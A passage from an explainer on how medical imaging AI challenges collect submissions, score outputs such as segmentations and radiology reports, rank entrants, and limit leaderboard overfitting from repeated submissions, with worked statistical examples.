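2. The platform sends it "health" requests until it replies that it is ready.
3. The platform puts the files for one case in a folder called `/input`, with a list of what they are.
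4. The platform sends an "invoke" request. The algorithm reads the case, writes its answer to a folder called `/output` and reports that it has finished.
5. The container stops, and the platform collects the output.

The time limit for each case applies to step 4, so a participant who waits until then to load a large model may run out of time.

The organisers define the inputs and outputs in advance, and a phase can have more than one combination of them. For example, some patients may have an earlier CT scan for comparison and others may not. Grand Challenge's *Define Inputs and Outputs* requires every algorithm to handle all the combinations in a phase, so a team cannot enter a system that works only for patients with an earlier scan.

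The platform also checks the form of the output. Many challenges use JSON, a text format for named values, and describe the permitted contents in a JSON schema. For breast MRI, a schema could require three numbers from 0 to 1 for each breast. Grand Challenge's *Sockets* explains that the platform checks JSON data against the schema and masks against a list of allowed voxel values, and does not store a mask that contains any other value. The instructions for HANCOTHON25, a challenge on head and neck cancer, describe how it published its schemas with an example algorithm so participants could test their files beforehand. A schema would not detect swapped answers for the left and right breasts, and an ordinary JSON schema cannot check that three scores add up to 1.

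DoseRAD2026 has one of the more complicated formats. Each run has ten slots for images and ten for results, and the algorithm must put a one-voxel placeholder in any result slot it does not need. It must also set very small doses to zero, because stray values make the platform more expensive to run. The organisers count failures to do this in a separate score for implementation errors, and they may ban a team that fails too often.

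### The evaluation container and the trial phase

According to Grand Challenge's *Evaluation*, the organisers' evaluation container, which holds the scoring program, must handle wrong file names, duplicate folders and incomplete submissions. If it stops with an error, the participant sees the last line of the error message, so organisers should make that line useful, for example by giving the expected and actual numbers of images. If it runs without an error, it writes a file with scores for each case and for the whole set, and the organisers choose which score determines the ranking.

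According to Grand Challenge's *Automated Evaluation*, the platform keeps the algorithms' outputs, so if the organisers find a mistake in the scoring program, they can replace it and rescore the outputs without rerunning any algorithm.

Trial phases catch format errors before they affect the ranking. HECKTOR 2026 starts with a check on three images, then runs a validation phase on about 50 and a final test on about 400. HANCOTHON25 used five patients from the training data for its trial. ODELIA2025 released its training images as NIfTI files but gave the containers MHA files, so a system that had worked on a team's own computers could fail on the platform. It required at least one successful trial before a team could enter the final. PANTHER's *Submission of Inference Containers to the Open Development and Testing Phase*, for a challenge on pancreatic tumours, advises teams to upload the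 unaltered template first. If that fails, the fault is in the set-up rather than the team's model.

### Turning text into scorable answers

Report-writing challenges accept free text. REG2025's *Submission Evaluation*, for reports on microscope slides, required one JSON file with an identifier and a report for each slide. The organisers did not score files with invalid JSON, and they had to judge how well each report matched the reference. For questions about diagnosis, researchers can get a simpler answer from a vision-language model in three main ways.

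The simplest submission is a fixed choice. MedReason's *Benchmarking Medical MLLM Reasoning under Domain Shift* (2026), from a MICCAI challenge, requires one option for each multiple-choice question. This makes scoring easy, but the list gives the model a hint that a radiologist doesn't have, since the right diagnosis is always on it. MedReason also includes open questions, for which the system must return its reasoning and its final answer separately, so that a scorer does not mistake a diagnosis ruled out in the reasoning for the final answer.

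Organisers can also restrict a language model's output to a schema. The model writes in small pieces called tokens, and software can block any token that would break the schema. Wei and colleagues used this method when they made REVEAL-CXR's labels, though not to score submissions. Their schema allowed a model to choose only from the 12 findings or "None". The method guarantees that a program can read the answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

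The third way is to let the model write freely and have a second model extract the answer. This is closest to ordinary use, but the second model's mistakes affect the score. Suppose it marks 5% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right. A system that is right 80% of the time would score 77%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 86%, so the gap between them would shrink from ten points to nine. The problem would be more serious if the second model made more mistakes with one system's writing style than with another's. Radiologists can measure these errors by checking a sample by hand.

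Models may also refuse to answer, for example by advising the user to see a doctor. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 64 of the other 80 right. It scores 80% if the organisers leave out refusals and 64% if they count them as wrong. A model that answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right would rank below it under the first rule and above it under the second. Counting refusals as wrong also rewards guessing, since guessing at random on the 20 refused questions, with five options each, would add about four right answers. The fairest approach is to publish the rule in advance and report the refusal rate next to the score.

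### Image formats and shared vocabularies

The input also needs a standard form. Hospitals store images in DICOM, a format that keeps the full range of brightness and details such as pixel spacing and the make of the scanner. Many public datasets hold smaller PNG or JPEG copies instead, which Wei and colleagues criticise for losing information. REVEAL-CXR uses DICOM, and most of its images have pixels 0.139 mm apart. At that spacing, a 3 mm nodule on an X-ray 43 cm tall would be about 22 pixels wide. If the image were shrunk to 1,024 pixels in height, the nodule would be about seven pixels wide, and at 224 pixels it would be less than two.

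PNG and JPEG copies also usually have only 256 shades of grey, while a CT scan has thousands. Whoever converts the scan must choose which tissues to show clearly, and a setting that suits the lungs can hide a bleed in the liver. Many vision-language models accept only ordinary image files, so organisers who test them should convert the images the same way for every model and publish the settings. DICOM files keep the full range of greys, but a model could use the scanner details in them to predict which hospital an image came from, as Zech's pneumonia model did from the images themselves.

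Shared vocabularies standardize the terms for findings, as DICOM standardizes the format of images. RadLex is the RSNA's list of radiology terms, SNOMED CT covers clinical medicine, and LOINC covers tests and observations. Wei and colleagues list a definition and codes from all three for nine of their 12 findings. A lung nodule, for instance, is at most 3 cm across, and anything larger is a mass. Without such a rule, two benchmarks could label the same 3.5 cm spot differently.

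Codes do not remove every ambiguity. REVEAL-CXR uses a code for aneurysms in general, but the instructions for the labelling model limit "aneurysm" to the aorta. In the RSNA's 2025 contest, the word covered only aneurysms in the brain. REVEAL-CXR also defines an enlarged heart by its width on a back-to-front X-ray, but front-to-back images, which make the heart look bigger, outnumber back-to-front ones in the set by about seven to one.

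### What a fixed format leaves out

A system gets no credit for a finding that has no column. In the abdominal CT benchmark, a system that detects a slow-growing kidney tumour scores the same as one that misses it, because the ten categories cover only acute disease. Broad categories also group together conditions that are treated differently. In REVEAL-CXR, pneumonia, bleeding into the lung and a partly collapsed lung can all count as "airspace opacity".

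Submission formats often discard uncertainty as well. When Wei and colleagues used GPT-4o to revise labels from the radiologists' notes, they told it to leave out any disease the radiologist was not certain about. A "possible nodule" would become no nodule. Probabilities show how uncertain a finding is without showing why. A score of 0.5 could mean that the patient moved during the scan or that a clear image showed an ambiguous shadow, and a doctor might repeat the scan only in the first case.

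Some challenges also ask systems to report their confidence. In *clarification on submission files*, dlabella29 (2024), a participant in a 2024 challenge on abdominal organs, understood that each algorithm had to return an outline of the organs and a separate map of its confidence, from 0 to 1, for the kidneys, pancreas and liver. A 2025 challenge on pancreatic cancer scored whether systems' stated confidence was justified. According to CURVAS-PDACVI's *Evaluation* (2025), the first-place entry had a calibration error of 0.018, meaning its stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about two percentage points on average.

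## How are outputs scored and ranked?

Once all the answers are in the same form, the organisers score each system's answers and use the scores to rank the systems. Choices at either step can change which system wins.

### Scores for diagnoses and outlines

To calculate an AUC, a program pairs every patient who has the disease with every patient who does not. It then counts the pairs in which the diseased patient got the higher probability, with ties counting as half:

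AUC = correctly ordered pairs / (patients with the disease × patients without it).

Suppose a system assigns appendicitis probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three patients who have the condition, and 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four who don't. Matching each patient who has appendicitis with each who doesn't gives 12 pairs. The patient with appendicitis has the higher probability in 10 of them, so the AUC is 0.83.

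AUC is a good guide to how well a system could put the most likely cases at the top of a radiologist's queue, but it does not take the operating point into account. If the system divided all seven probabilities by ten, its AUC would still be 0.83, but a hospital with an alert threshold of 0.5 would get no alerts.

Averaging AUCs across diagnoses, as the RSNA plans to do for its abdominal CT benchmark, can hide a serious weakness. A system with an AUC of 0.95 on nine diagnoses and 0.60 on free air would average 0.915 and rank above a system with 0.91 on all ten, even though it is not much better than chance at detecting free air, a sign of a hole in the bowel. Publishing the ten AUCs separately would reveal the weakness.

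Log loss measures how well the probabilities themselves match what happened. If *p* is the probability that the system gave, the loss for one case is

−ln(*p*) if the patient has the disease, and −ln(1 − *p*) if not,

and the score is the average over all cases, with lower being better. For a patient with appendicitis, an answer of 0.9 costs 0.11, an answer of 0.6 costs 0.51 and an answer of 0.01 costs 4.61. One confident mistake therefore costs as much as about 44 correct answers at 90% confidence. This is useful when doctors will act on the probability, for instance to decide whether a 5% risk justifies another scan. Log loss also depends on prevalence. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, a program that answers 0.01 for everybody, without looking at any images, gets an excellent-looking 0.056.

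F1 scores yes-or-no answers at a single operating point:

F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + missed cases).

In the Basar study, the software found 19 collapsed lungs, missed two and raised 21 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 38/61, or 0.62. F1 doesn't count the healthy patients whom a system correctly clears, so a system can't score high just because most patients are healthy. But it gives a missed collapsed lung, which can kill, the same weight as a false alarm that a radiologist dismisses in seconds. F1 also falls as the disease becomes rarer. In a clinic where one patient in 200 had a collapsed lung, the same software would have an F1 of about 0.28.

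The Dice score, the usual measure for outlines, applies the F1 formula to voxels instead of patients:

Dice = 2 × voxels in both outlines / (voxels in the system's outline + voxels in the reference outline).

If the reference tumour has 1,000 voxels and the system marks 800, of which 720 are inside the tumour, the Dice score is (2 × 720)/(1,000 + 800), or 0.80. A doctor can use Dice to judge roughly how far to trust a measurement of the tumour's volume, but it is a poor guide to whether the system finds small tumours. A system that outlines a 1,000-voxel tumour perfectly but misses a second tumour of ten voxels scores 0.995.

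Dice also gives little information about where the errors are, which matters to a surgeon or radiotherapist. Many organisers therefore add the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point on one outline to the nearest point on the other. One stray voxel on the far side of the body can make this distance very large, so some use a version called HD95, which ignores the most distant 5% of points.

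### Scoring a written report

Reports are harder to score, because two good radiologists will describe the same X-ray in different words. The oldest automatic scores, BLEU and ROUGE, come from research on translation and summarising, and measure how many words and phrases the system's report shares with the radiologist's. If the radiologist wrote "No pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion", a system that wrote "No pneumothorax. Small right pleural effusion" would match five of six words despite putting the fluid on the wrong side. A system that wrote "Left lung base shows a little fluid. No collapsed lung" would match only two, though its report is correct. BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, gives more credit for synonyms but doesn't measure whether a difference matters to the patient.

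Finding-based scores compare the medical content of reports. RadGraph extracts the clinical terms from each report and the relations between them, such as the size and location of an effusion. The score is the F1 of the overlap. RadCliQ combines several automatic scores into one number meant to approximate radiologists' judgement. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) argue in *RadMatch* that such scores ignore how serious a mistake is and often fail on findings described as absent or uncertain.

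The newest scores have a large language model compare the two reports. GREEN, from 2024, prompts the model to count the findings that match and the clinically significant errors. The errors are of six kinds: false findings, missed findings, wrong locations, wrong severity, comparisons with an earlier scan that the reference does not make, and missed changes since an earlier scan. The score is

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors).

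Under GREEN, a report with four matched findings and one significant error scores 0.8. If the system adds five routine statements that are also in the reference, such as "the ribs are normal", the score rises to 0.9 even though the error remains. This weakness affected training when another team used GREEN to train report-writing models. It rewarded reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly because of repetition, according to Corbière and colleagues.

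FineRadScore, also from 2024, has the language model list the line-by-line corrections that would turn the system's report into the radiologist's, and grade how serious each one is. The grades depend on the model's own judgement. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, replaced that judgement with guidelines written with chest radiologists. CRIMSON gives each abnormal finding a weight: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it should change the patient's care but is not urgent, 0.25 if it is merely worth recording, and 0 if it is harmless or expected at the patient's age. Calcium in the aorta gets no weight in a 75-year-old but does in a 25-year-old. Normal findings don't count, so padding a report with them doesn't help. The score is

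CRIMSON = (credit for correct findings − weight of false findings) / total weight of the findings in the reference.

For example, a patient may have a tension pneumothorax, which is urgent and has a weight of 1, and a moderate effusion, which is not urgent and has a weight of 0.5. The total weight is 1.5. A system that reports the pneumothorax, misses the effusion and invents a lung nodule (0.5) scores (1 − 0.5)/1.5, or 0.33. If it had reported the effusion and missed the pneumothorax, it would have scored (0.5 − 0.5)/1.5, or 0. A report that called everything normal would also score 0 for this patient, so a doctor would have gained nothing from the draft. A correct finding with a significant mistake in a detail, such as the wrong side, gets partial credit. If false findings outweigh the credit, the score is negative, and a second formula keeps it above −1.

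Researchers test these scores by checking whether they rank reports in the same order as radiologists do. Kendall's tau measures the agreement, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. On a set of 50 chest X-ray cases in which six radiologists had counted the errors, CRIMSON's tau ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 and GREEN's from 0.62 to 0.70, depending on how the researchers had picked the reports. CRIMSON's added complexity therefore gained almost nothing on these cases. On 30 difficult comparisons that Baharoon and colleagues designed to test exactly the qualities they had built into CRIMSON, it got all 30 right and GREEN got ten.

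CRIMSON has done worse on test sets other than its developers' own. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (Bologna, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested several scores on two other expert-rated sets, one of chest X-rays and one covering nine types of imaging. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, GREEN's tau was 0.33 on the chest X-rays and 0.42 on the mixed set, CRIMSON's was 0.26 and 0.22, and FineRadScore's was 0.17 and 0.14. The comparison is a little unfair to CRIMSON, which was designed for chest X-rays and a stronger model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, FineRadScore's tau on the chest X-rays more than doubled to 0.38, above GREEN's 0.32. A leaderboard that scores reports this way should therefore name the judging model and keep its version fixed.

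Bologna et al., Corbière et al. and Baharoon et al. each proposed a score and found that it agreed with radiologists better than most or all of the scores they compared it with. A hospital should give more weight to comparisons in which researchers tested only scores that others had proposed.

Disagreement between radiologists also limits how good any of these scores can be. Corbière and colleagues had radiologists list the errors in 300 CT reports, with two radiologists reviewing each report. The tau between the two was 0.69 for the number of all errors but only 0.40 for the number of clinically significant ones. They agreed much less about clinical significance, which GREEN and CRIMSON try to measure.

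Corbière and colleagues also suggest that organisers score a fixed, entirely normal report alongside the real entries, which would take little effort. The fixed report had 0.38 significant errors per patient on a set of mostly normal chest X-rays and 5.34 on a set of abdominal CT scans. Most of the CT models they tested did worse than the fixed report. A system's error count is hard to interpret without the fixed report's count on the same test set.

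### Radiologists as judges

All of these scores treat the original radiologist's report as correct. The Healthcare AI Challenge uses clinicians' ratings instead. Keith Dreyer, who leads the project, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham pits AI models against each other in arena-style challenge* that clinicians grade each model's answer on a scale of expertise from medical student to attending physician (a fully qualified specialist). The best models compete against human clinicians in later rounds.

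At the American College of Radiology's 2025 meeting, radiologists viewed chest X-rays, each with a report written by either an AI or a radiologist. They judged whether each report was clinically accurate before learning its source, and found 65.4% of the AI reports and 79.6% of the radiologists' reports acceptable. These preliminary figures come from *Harrison.ai's Foundation Model Achieves Breakthrough Results in Independent US Healthcare AI Challenge*, a press release from the company whose model wrote the AI reports. The company adds that the judges could not reliably tell the two kinds of report apart, which matters because judges who recognise an AI's style are no longer blinded.

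The radiologists rejected about a fifth of the reports written by other radiologists. A score such as GREEN would have treated those reports as correct and penalised a system for disagreeing with them. Judges who look at the image can also credit a system for a finding that the original radiologist missed.

Human judges who see only the image, like any panel of readers, can miss a cancer that a biopsy would reveal. Human judging is also slow to repeat, because each new model needs a new round with new judges, who may be stricter or more lenient than the last. The 2,840 evaluations covered only 117 reports, about 24 evaluations each. That is plenty to learn what radiologists think of those reports, but they are a small sample of the X-rays a hospital sees.

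### From scores to a ranking

Most challenges either average each system's scores over all the cases and rank the averages, or rank the systems on each case and average the ranks. Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2019) call the first method aggregate-then-rank and the second rank-then-aggregate in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*.

Say two systems outline a tumour in five patients. System A has a Dice score of 0.90 on four of them and 0.20 on the fifth. System B has 0.85 on the same four and 0.80 on the fifth.

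| Ranking rule | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.76 | 0.84 | B |
| Median score | 0.90 | 0.85 | A |
| Average rank over the five patients (lower is better) | 1.2 | 1.8 | A |
| Mean score, if A submits nothing for the fifth patient and the organisers ignore the gap | 0.90 | 0.84 | A |
| Mean score, if A submits nothing for the fifth patient and the organisers count it as 0 | 0.72 | 0.84 | B |

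The mean is the better rule for software whose outlines nobody will check, because a single failure could harm a patient. If a doctor reviews every outline and redraws the bad ones, System A may save more time. Wiesenfarth and colleagues note that organisers typically give missing cases an unfavourable score, and TrackRAD2025 did so.

When a challenge uses several scores, organisers often rank the systems on each score and average the ranks. This avoids adding a Dice score to a distance in millimetres, but it means a new entrant can change the order of two existing systems. Suppose System A beats System B on Dice and B beats A on Hausdorff distance, so they tie. If a weak third system then comes last on Dice and between them on distance, A's average rank becomes 2 and B's stays at 1.5, so B wins. Scores that measure nearly the same thing also count double. On one of ReXrank's datasets, BERTScore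 and RadCliQ had a correlation of 0.90.

ReXrank reports eight scores for each model and ranks the models by one of them. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024–25 ReXrank challenge, which used FineRadScore for the ranking. One model came first on four of the other scores but sixth on FineRadScore, and the model with the best GREEN score came eighth. Rajpurkar's group, which runs ReXrank, also helped to develop FineRadScore and built MedVersa, the top-ranked model. Publishing all eight scores at least lets readers see how much the ranking depends on the choice of score.

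### The 2018 study of challenge rankings

Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Is the winner really the best?*, were the first to examine systematically how much the choice of scores and ranking methods matters. They catalogued 150 biomedical imaging challenges held up to the end of 2016, with 549 tasks in total. Organisers had used 97 different scores and ten methods of combining several scores into a final rank. They explained how they had computed the ranking for only 36% of tasks, and how they had handled missing results for only 18%.

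The researchers then asked the organisers of all 14 segmentation challenges from 2015 for every algorithm's result on every test case, and 13 supplied them. The researchers dropped tasks with fewer than three algorithms or only one test case, which left 56 tasks. They then recomputed the rankings, changing one thing at a time.

| What the researchers changed | What happened to the ranking |
|---|---|
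| Replaced the Hausdorff distance with HD95 | In one task, the algorithm in tenth and last place came first |
| Used outlines by a different expert as the reference | The ranking changed in 2 of 13 comparisons with Dice, 6 with the Hausdorff distance and 8 with HD95 |
| Redrew the test cases at random 1,000 times | The same algorithm won throughout in 21% of tasks with Dice, 11% with the Hausdorff distance and 9% with HD95 |
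| Removed a single test case | In one task, two-thirds of the losing teams could come first, depending on the case removed |
| Dropped each losing algorithm's worst results and ignored the gaps | A quarter of the 419 losing algorithms would have won |

In bootstrapping, the computer draws 20 cases with replacement from a test set of 20, so that some cases appear more than once and others not at all, and then ranks the algorithms again. If the winner changes often across repeated draws, its lead depended on a few particular patients.

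The researchers built these rankings themselves, each from a single score, so they don't show that any particular challenge gave its prize to the wrong team. Small test sets also explain some of the instability, since the median task in the full survey had only 20 test cases. Even so, a reader could not have told from the official tables which wins were reliable. Rankings were more stable with the mean than with the median, and when organisers averaged scores before ranking teams. Dice gave more stable rankings than either distance measure, but a radiotherapist may care more about distance.

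The study led the MICCAI conference to give its 2018 challenge organisers a structured form with 40 items on challenge design, including the ranking method and the treatment of missing data, and to require them to complete at least 90%. The 16 proposals covered a median of 100% of the items, while earlier challenges had reported a median of 53%. Test sets have also grown, from a median of 20 cases to the 102 that Reinke and colleagues found in later challenges.

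Wiesenfarth and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2018 study, released challengeR, free software that runs the bootstrap and plots the results. Among 83 earlier challenges with journal papers, they had found none that charted the uncertainty of its ranking. To illustrate the danger of ignoring this uncertainty, they invented a challenge in which a computer drew the scores of five algorithms from the same distribution. The algorithms were equally good by design, but they still appeared in first to fifth place in a results table.

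### False claims of superiority

Research papers have the same problem as challenges. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 347 papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference, 126 on classification and 221 on segmentation. More than 80% claimed that a new method beat the existing ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported this with a significance test. The median lead over the next-best method was 0.01, measured by accuracy for classification and by Dice score for segmentation. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

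For each paper that gave enough detail (43 on classification and 131 on segmentation), the researchers estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was really as good as the winner or better. This depends on the size of the lead, the size of the test set and how often the two methods succeed on the same cases. If two classifiers get nearly all the same images right, even a small lead is informative, because few cases could have gone either way by luck. Papers almost never report this overlap, so the researchers estimated it for classification by running five standard networks on 12 other classification tasks, and for segmentation from the results of an earlier challenge with 19 entrants.

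The probability of a false claim was above 5% for 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the outlining papers. It was above 30% for 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the outlining papers. A claim with a 30% probability of being false is still more likely to be true than not, but the evidence is too weak to support the word "outperforms". The results were similar when the researchers assumed more or less overlap between methods. Outlining papers had lower probabilities of false claims despite smaller test sets, because an outline provides information at every voxel, while a classified image is only right or wrong.

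To support a typical lead of 0.01, classification papers would need test sets of about 4,000 images, at least eight times the usual size. Segmentation papers would need roughly 620, about ten times the usual size.

### A five-point lead on 100 hidden cases

The RSNA's chest X-ray benchmark holds back 100 studies, so it is worth working out what a test of that size can show. If a system gets 80 of 100 cases right, the 95% interval for its true accuracy is about

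80% ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 80% ± 8 points.

The top system's accuracy on similar patients could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Suppose the runner-up gets 75 cases right. Because both systems were tested on the same cases, the organisers can compare them case by case.

| | Runner-up right | Runner-up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leader right | 68 | 12 |
| Leader wrong | 7 | 13 |

The 81 cases on which both systems were right or both were wrong don't show which is better. Of the other 19, the leader got 12 right and the runner-up got 7. If the systems were equally good, each of these 19 cases would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about 36% of the time, giving a p-value of 0.36, far above the conventional limit of 0.05. The formula that Christodoulou and colleagues use instead estimates the probability that the runner-up is as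 good or better, which is about 13%. This differs from the p-value, which is calculated by assuming that the systems are equally good.

Comparing the two systems case by case puts the leader's true advantage between about −3.5 and 13.5 points, a margin of 8.5 points in each direction. With separate tests of 100 cases each, the margin would have been about 12 points.

A larger test set is the obvious remedy. If the systems kept disagreeing at the same rate, organisers would need about 600 cases to have an 80% chance of confirming a true five-point lead, and about 15,000 for a one-point lead. The 15,000 figure is higher than the 4,000 images above mainly because it allows for the better system scoring poorly by chance. The 250 to 500 private cases that the RSNA would like for its abdominal CT benchmark are too few to reliably separate systems whose accuracy differs by five points.

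More entrants make the problem worse. If ten systems each had a true accuracy of 80% and made their mistakes independently, the best score on 100 cases would be expected to reach about 86% by luck alone. Real systems share many mistakes, which reduces the effect, but repeated submissions by the same team increase it. Wiesenfarth and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold when a challenge compares many pairs of systems. With their suggested correction, a leader facing nine rivals would need a p-value below about 0.006 against at least one of them before the organisers could call any difference real. If the leader and that rival disagreed on 19 cases, the leader would have to be right on at least 16 of them.

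Organisers who cannot collect more cases can give the same rank to systems that the test cannot tell apart, and report each score with its uncertainty interval. Systems that share a rank may still differ in quality, because a small test set can miss a real difference. Organisers can also publish, for every pair of systems, how many cases each got right that the other got wrong. A hospital could then check a claimed lead without seeing the hidden images.

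## Why are submissions limited, and how long does a hidden test set last?

A hidden test set can become less reliable even if no participant ever sees a case, because every reported score reveals a little about the answers. A participant who submits often enough can raise their score without improving their system. Organisers therefore limit submissions, keep some cases for a final ranking, and eventually replace the set.

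### What participants learn from their scores

Suppose participants in a challenge must say whether each of 100 scans shows a bleed, and the platform reports their accuracy. A participant submits a file of answers, changes the answer for one scan and submits again. If the score rises by a point, the new answer is right. Repeating this for all 100 scans would reveal every answer.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a quicker attack that needs no medical knowledge. In one version, a participant submits many sets of random answers, reverses any set that scores below 50%, and takes a majority vote of them all. On 100 scans, each set then scores about 54% on average. A vote of 15 sets would score about 62% and a vote of 100 about 79%, but the method would do no better than chance on new patients. Hiding the images does not prevent this, because a container can compute an arbitrary answer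 from each image's pixels.

Most participants instead change a threshold or retrain the system, submit it, and keep whichever version scores best. The improvement in their scores is partly real and partly luck.

In the earlier example of ten systems, each with a true accuracy of 80% and independent mistakes, luck alone raised the best score on 100 cases to about 86%. With 15 such systems, the expected best score is about 87%, because scores on 100 cases vary by chance with a standard deviation of four points. On 1,600 cases the standard deviation is one point, and the expected best score is about 82%. These figures are the same whether 15 teams submit once each or one team submits 15 versions. The table extends the example to more submissions and larger test sets.

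| Cases in the test set | Best of 15 tries | Best of 100 tries | Best of 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 points too high | 9 points | 12 points |
| 1,600 | 1.7 points | 2.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 1.0 point | 1.3 points |

This effect shrinks when systems share mistakes and so disagree less often. If two of the systems above made independent mistakes, one would be right and the other wrong on about 32 of 100 cases. If this happened on only eight cases for each pair, the expected gain from picking the best of 15 would halve, to about 3.5 points. Successive versions of one team's system usually share most of their mistakes, so picking the best of 15 small adjustments gains less than picking the best of 15 unrelated systems.

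*Towards impactful challenges* (Marot, Rousseau and Xu, 2023) describes a physics contest in which a participant deliberately used repeated submissions to climb the public leaderboard. His computer resubmitted five times a day, the most the platform allowed, with slightly different settings each time. He finished first on the public leaderboard and seventh on the one computed from held-back data. The organisers learned how he had done it only because he mentioned it on his blog.

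### Caps and trial phases

Trial phases don't have to use hidden cases. ToothFairy2, a challenge on dental scans, ran trial submissions on four training cases, according to its *How To Submit*. Participants already had those cases, so they learned nothing about the hidden ones from the trials. TopBrain2025's *participation rules* describe a similar arrangement.

Teams can't learn from trials of this kind how their systems will cope with an unfamiliar hospital. Some challenges therefore add a validation phase on separate hidden cases. MAMA-MIA asked teams to outline breast tumours on MRI scans and predict how the tumours would respond to chemotherapy. The training scans came from the United States, and the validation and test scans came from Spain, Poland and Lithuania. Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* that they capped validation at one submission a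 day and 15 in all to limit overfitting, which here means tuning a system to the quirks of particular cases. The validation set had only 58 cases, so by the arithmetic above, the best of 15 independent tries would score about nine points too high. The final test used 516 other cases and allowed one submission, so teams could not carry over luck from validation.

Other organisers have set very different limits. The TriALS challenge on outlining liver lesions in CT scans allowed three validation submissions per task (Elbatel, Ghonim and colleagues, *TriALS*, 2026). The FOMO25 challenge on general-purpose models for brain MRI set no limit on validation, although the organisers ran every container by hand (*Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic*, 2026). Both allowed one final submission per task. Unlimited validation makes the validation leaderboard unreliable but does not harm the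 final ranking if the validation and final test cases are separate. In the RSNA's 2026 contest on knee MRI, Kaggle scored each entry on two parts of one test set (Kooklan, *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels*, 2026).

| Challenge | Before the final | Final | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAMA-MIA | One submission a day, 15 in all, on 58 hidden cases | One submission on 516 hidden cases | Garrucho and colleagues |
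| TriALS (2025) | Three validation submissions per task | One submission per task on 70 hidden cases | Elbatel and colleagues |
| DoseRAD2026 | Ten submissions per task variant | Two submissions per task variant | DoseRAD2026 |
| ToothFairy2 | Two submissions a week on four training cases | Three submissions on 50 hidden cases; the last one counts | ToothFairy2 |
| FOMO25 | Unlimited validation submissions | One submission per track and task | *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* |
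| RSNA knee MRI (2026) | Kaggle's daily cap, with a public score on about 30% of the test cases | A private score on the other 70% or so | Kooklan |

Allowing several attempts in the final phase lets some of the luck back in. If true accuracy is again 80%, counting the best of three independent attempts on 50 cases would overstate it by nearly five points on average. ToothFairy2 counts the last attempt instead, but a team that can see its scores can stop after a lucky one, and stopping at the right moments would still add about 3.6 points on average.

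EchoRisk's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the strictest arrangement. This 2026 heart ultrasound challenge has no leaderboard during development. Participants score their own systems on a labelled validation set and get an official result only on the hidden test set. No information about the hidden cases leaks during development, but a team whose system fails on them will find out too late to fix it.

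Caps work only if organisers can tell who is submitting. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023) notes that participants can get round them by coordinating between teams or registering more than once. DoseRAD2026 allows one account per team and disqualifies teams that use more, according to its *Timeline* (2026). Organisers can also leave a loophole by accident. In *Rules of the final submission* (2024), a discussion on a Grand Challenge forum, a participant asked whether a team of three could submit three times. The organiser checked and replied that the limits applied to each user, not each team, though the organisers would release only one result per team.

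A submission cap also cannot limit how often participants reuse data they hold themselves. Only 58 of the 4,407 training studies in the RSNA's knee contest had labels from expert readers. Eight of the ten highest-ranked teams published their methods, and all eight had compared versions of their training labels on those 58 studies. Some findings had as few as nine positive cases among the 58. Kooklan suggests that organisers hold back a second expert-labelled set until the end, so that teams can check their choices on studies they did not use to make them.

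### Public and private leaderboards

Kaggle usually divides the test set in two. During a contest, participants see a public leaderboard computed on one part, and the final ranking, or private leaderboard, uses the other. *Vasculature segmentation in 3D hierarchical phase-contrast tomography images of human kidneys* describes this procedure in a contest on tracing blood vessels in donated kidneys, where teams could submit code five times a day. Kaggle ran each entry on both parts but showed only the public score, and at the end each team chose up to two entries for the private ranking.

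The RSNA's 2025 brain aneurysm contest had 689 series (32%) in the public part and 1,472 (68%) in the private part. A larger public part would have given entrants steadier feedback but left fewer cases for the ranking that decided the prizes.

A drop from public to private score does not always mean overfitting, because the private cases may be harder. According to Correia de Verdier and colleagues, the private part of the aneurysm contest had 1,093 aneurysms (about 0.74 per series), and the public part had 397 (about 0.58). For its 2024 contest on the lower spine, the RSNA tried to make the parts similar by sampling within groups defined by hospital, age, sex and disease severity.

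In the knee contest, all of Kooklan's submissions scored 0.014 to 0.022 lower on the private part than on the public part. The first and weakest entry, which had the least opportunity to adapt to the public cases, had the largest drop, from 0.735 to 0.713. Two much stronger public models, which Kooklan copied and adjusted, fell from 0.958 to 0.942. If overfitting had caused the drop, the stronger entries should have lost more, so harder private cases are the more likely explanation.

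The private part of the test set protects against tuning to the public cases, but it cannot separate thousands of teams with nearly identical systems. Of 6,299 teams, 1,297 scored exactly 0.942 on it, probably because many had submitted the same publicly shared code. Kooklan added a small correction to one of the copied models, which raised its private score from 0.942 to 0.943 and put it above all 1,297, in 582nd place. Kooklan does not recommend the correction, since its benefit was too small to tell from rounding. Scores were just as close at the top, where the first ten teams ranged from 0.957 to 0.960. The best-placed teams share $77,000 in prizes (RSNA, 2026).

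### How much harm resubmission does in practice

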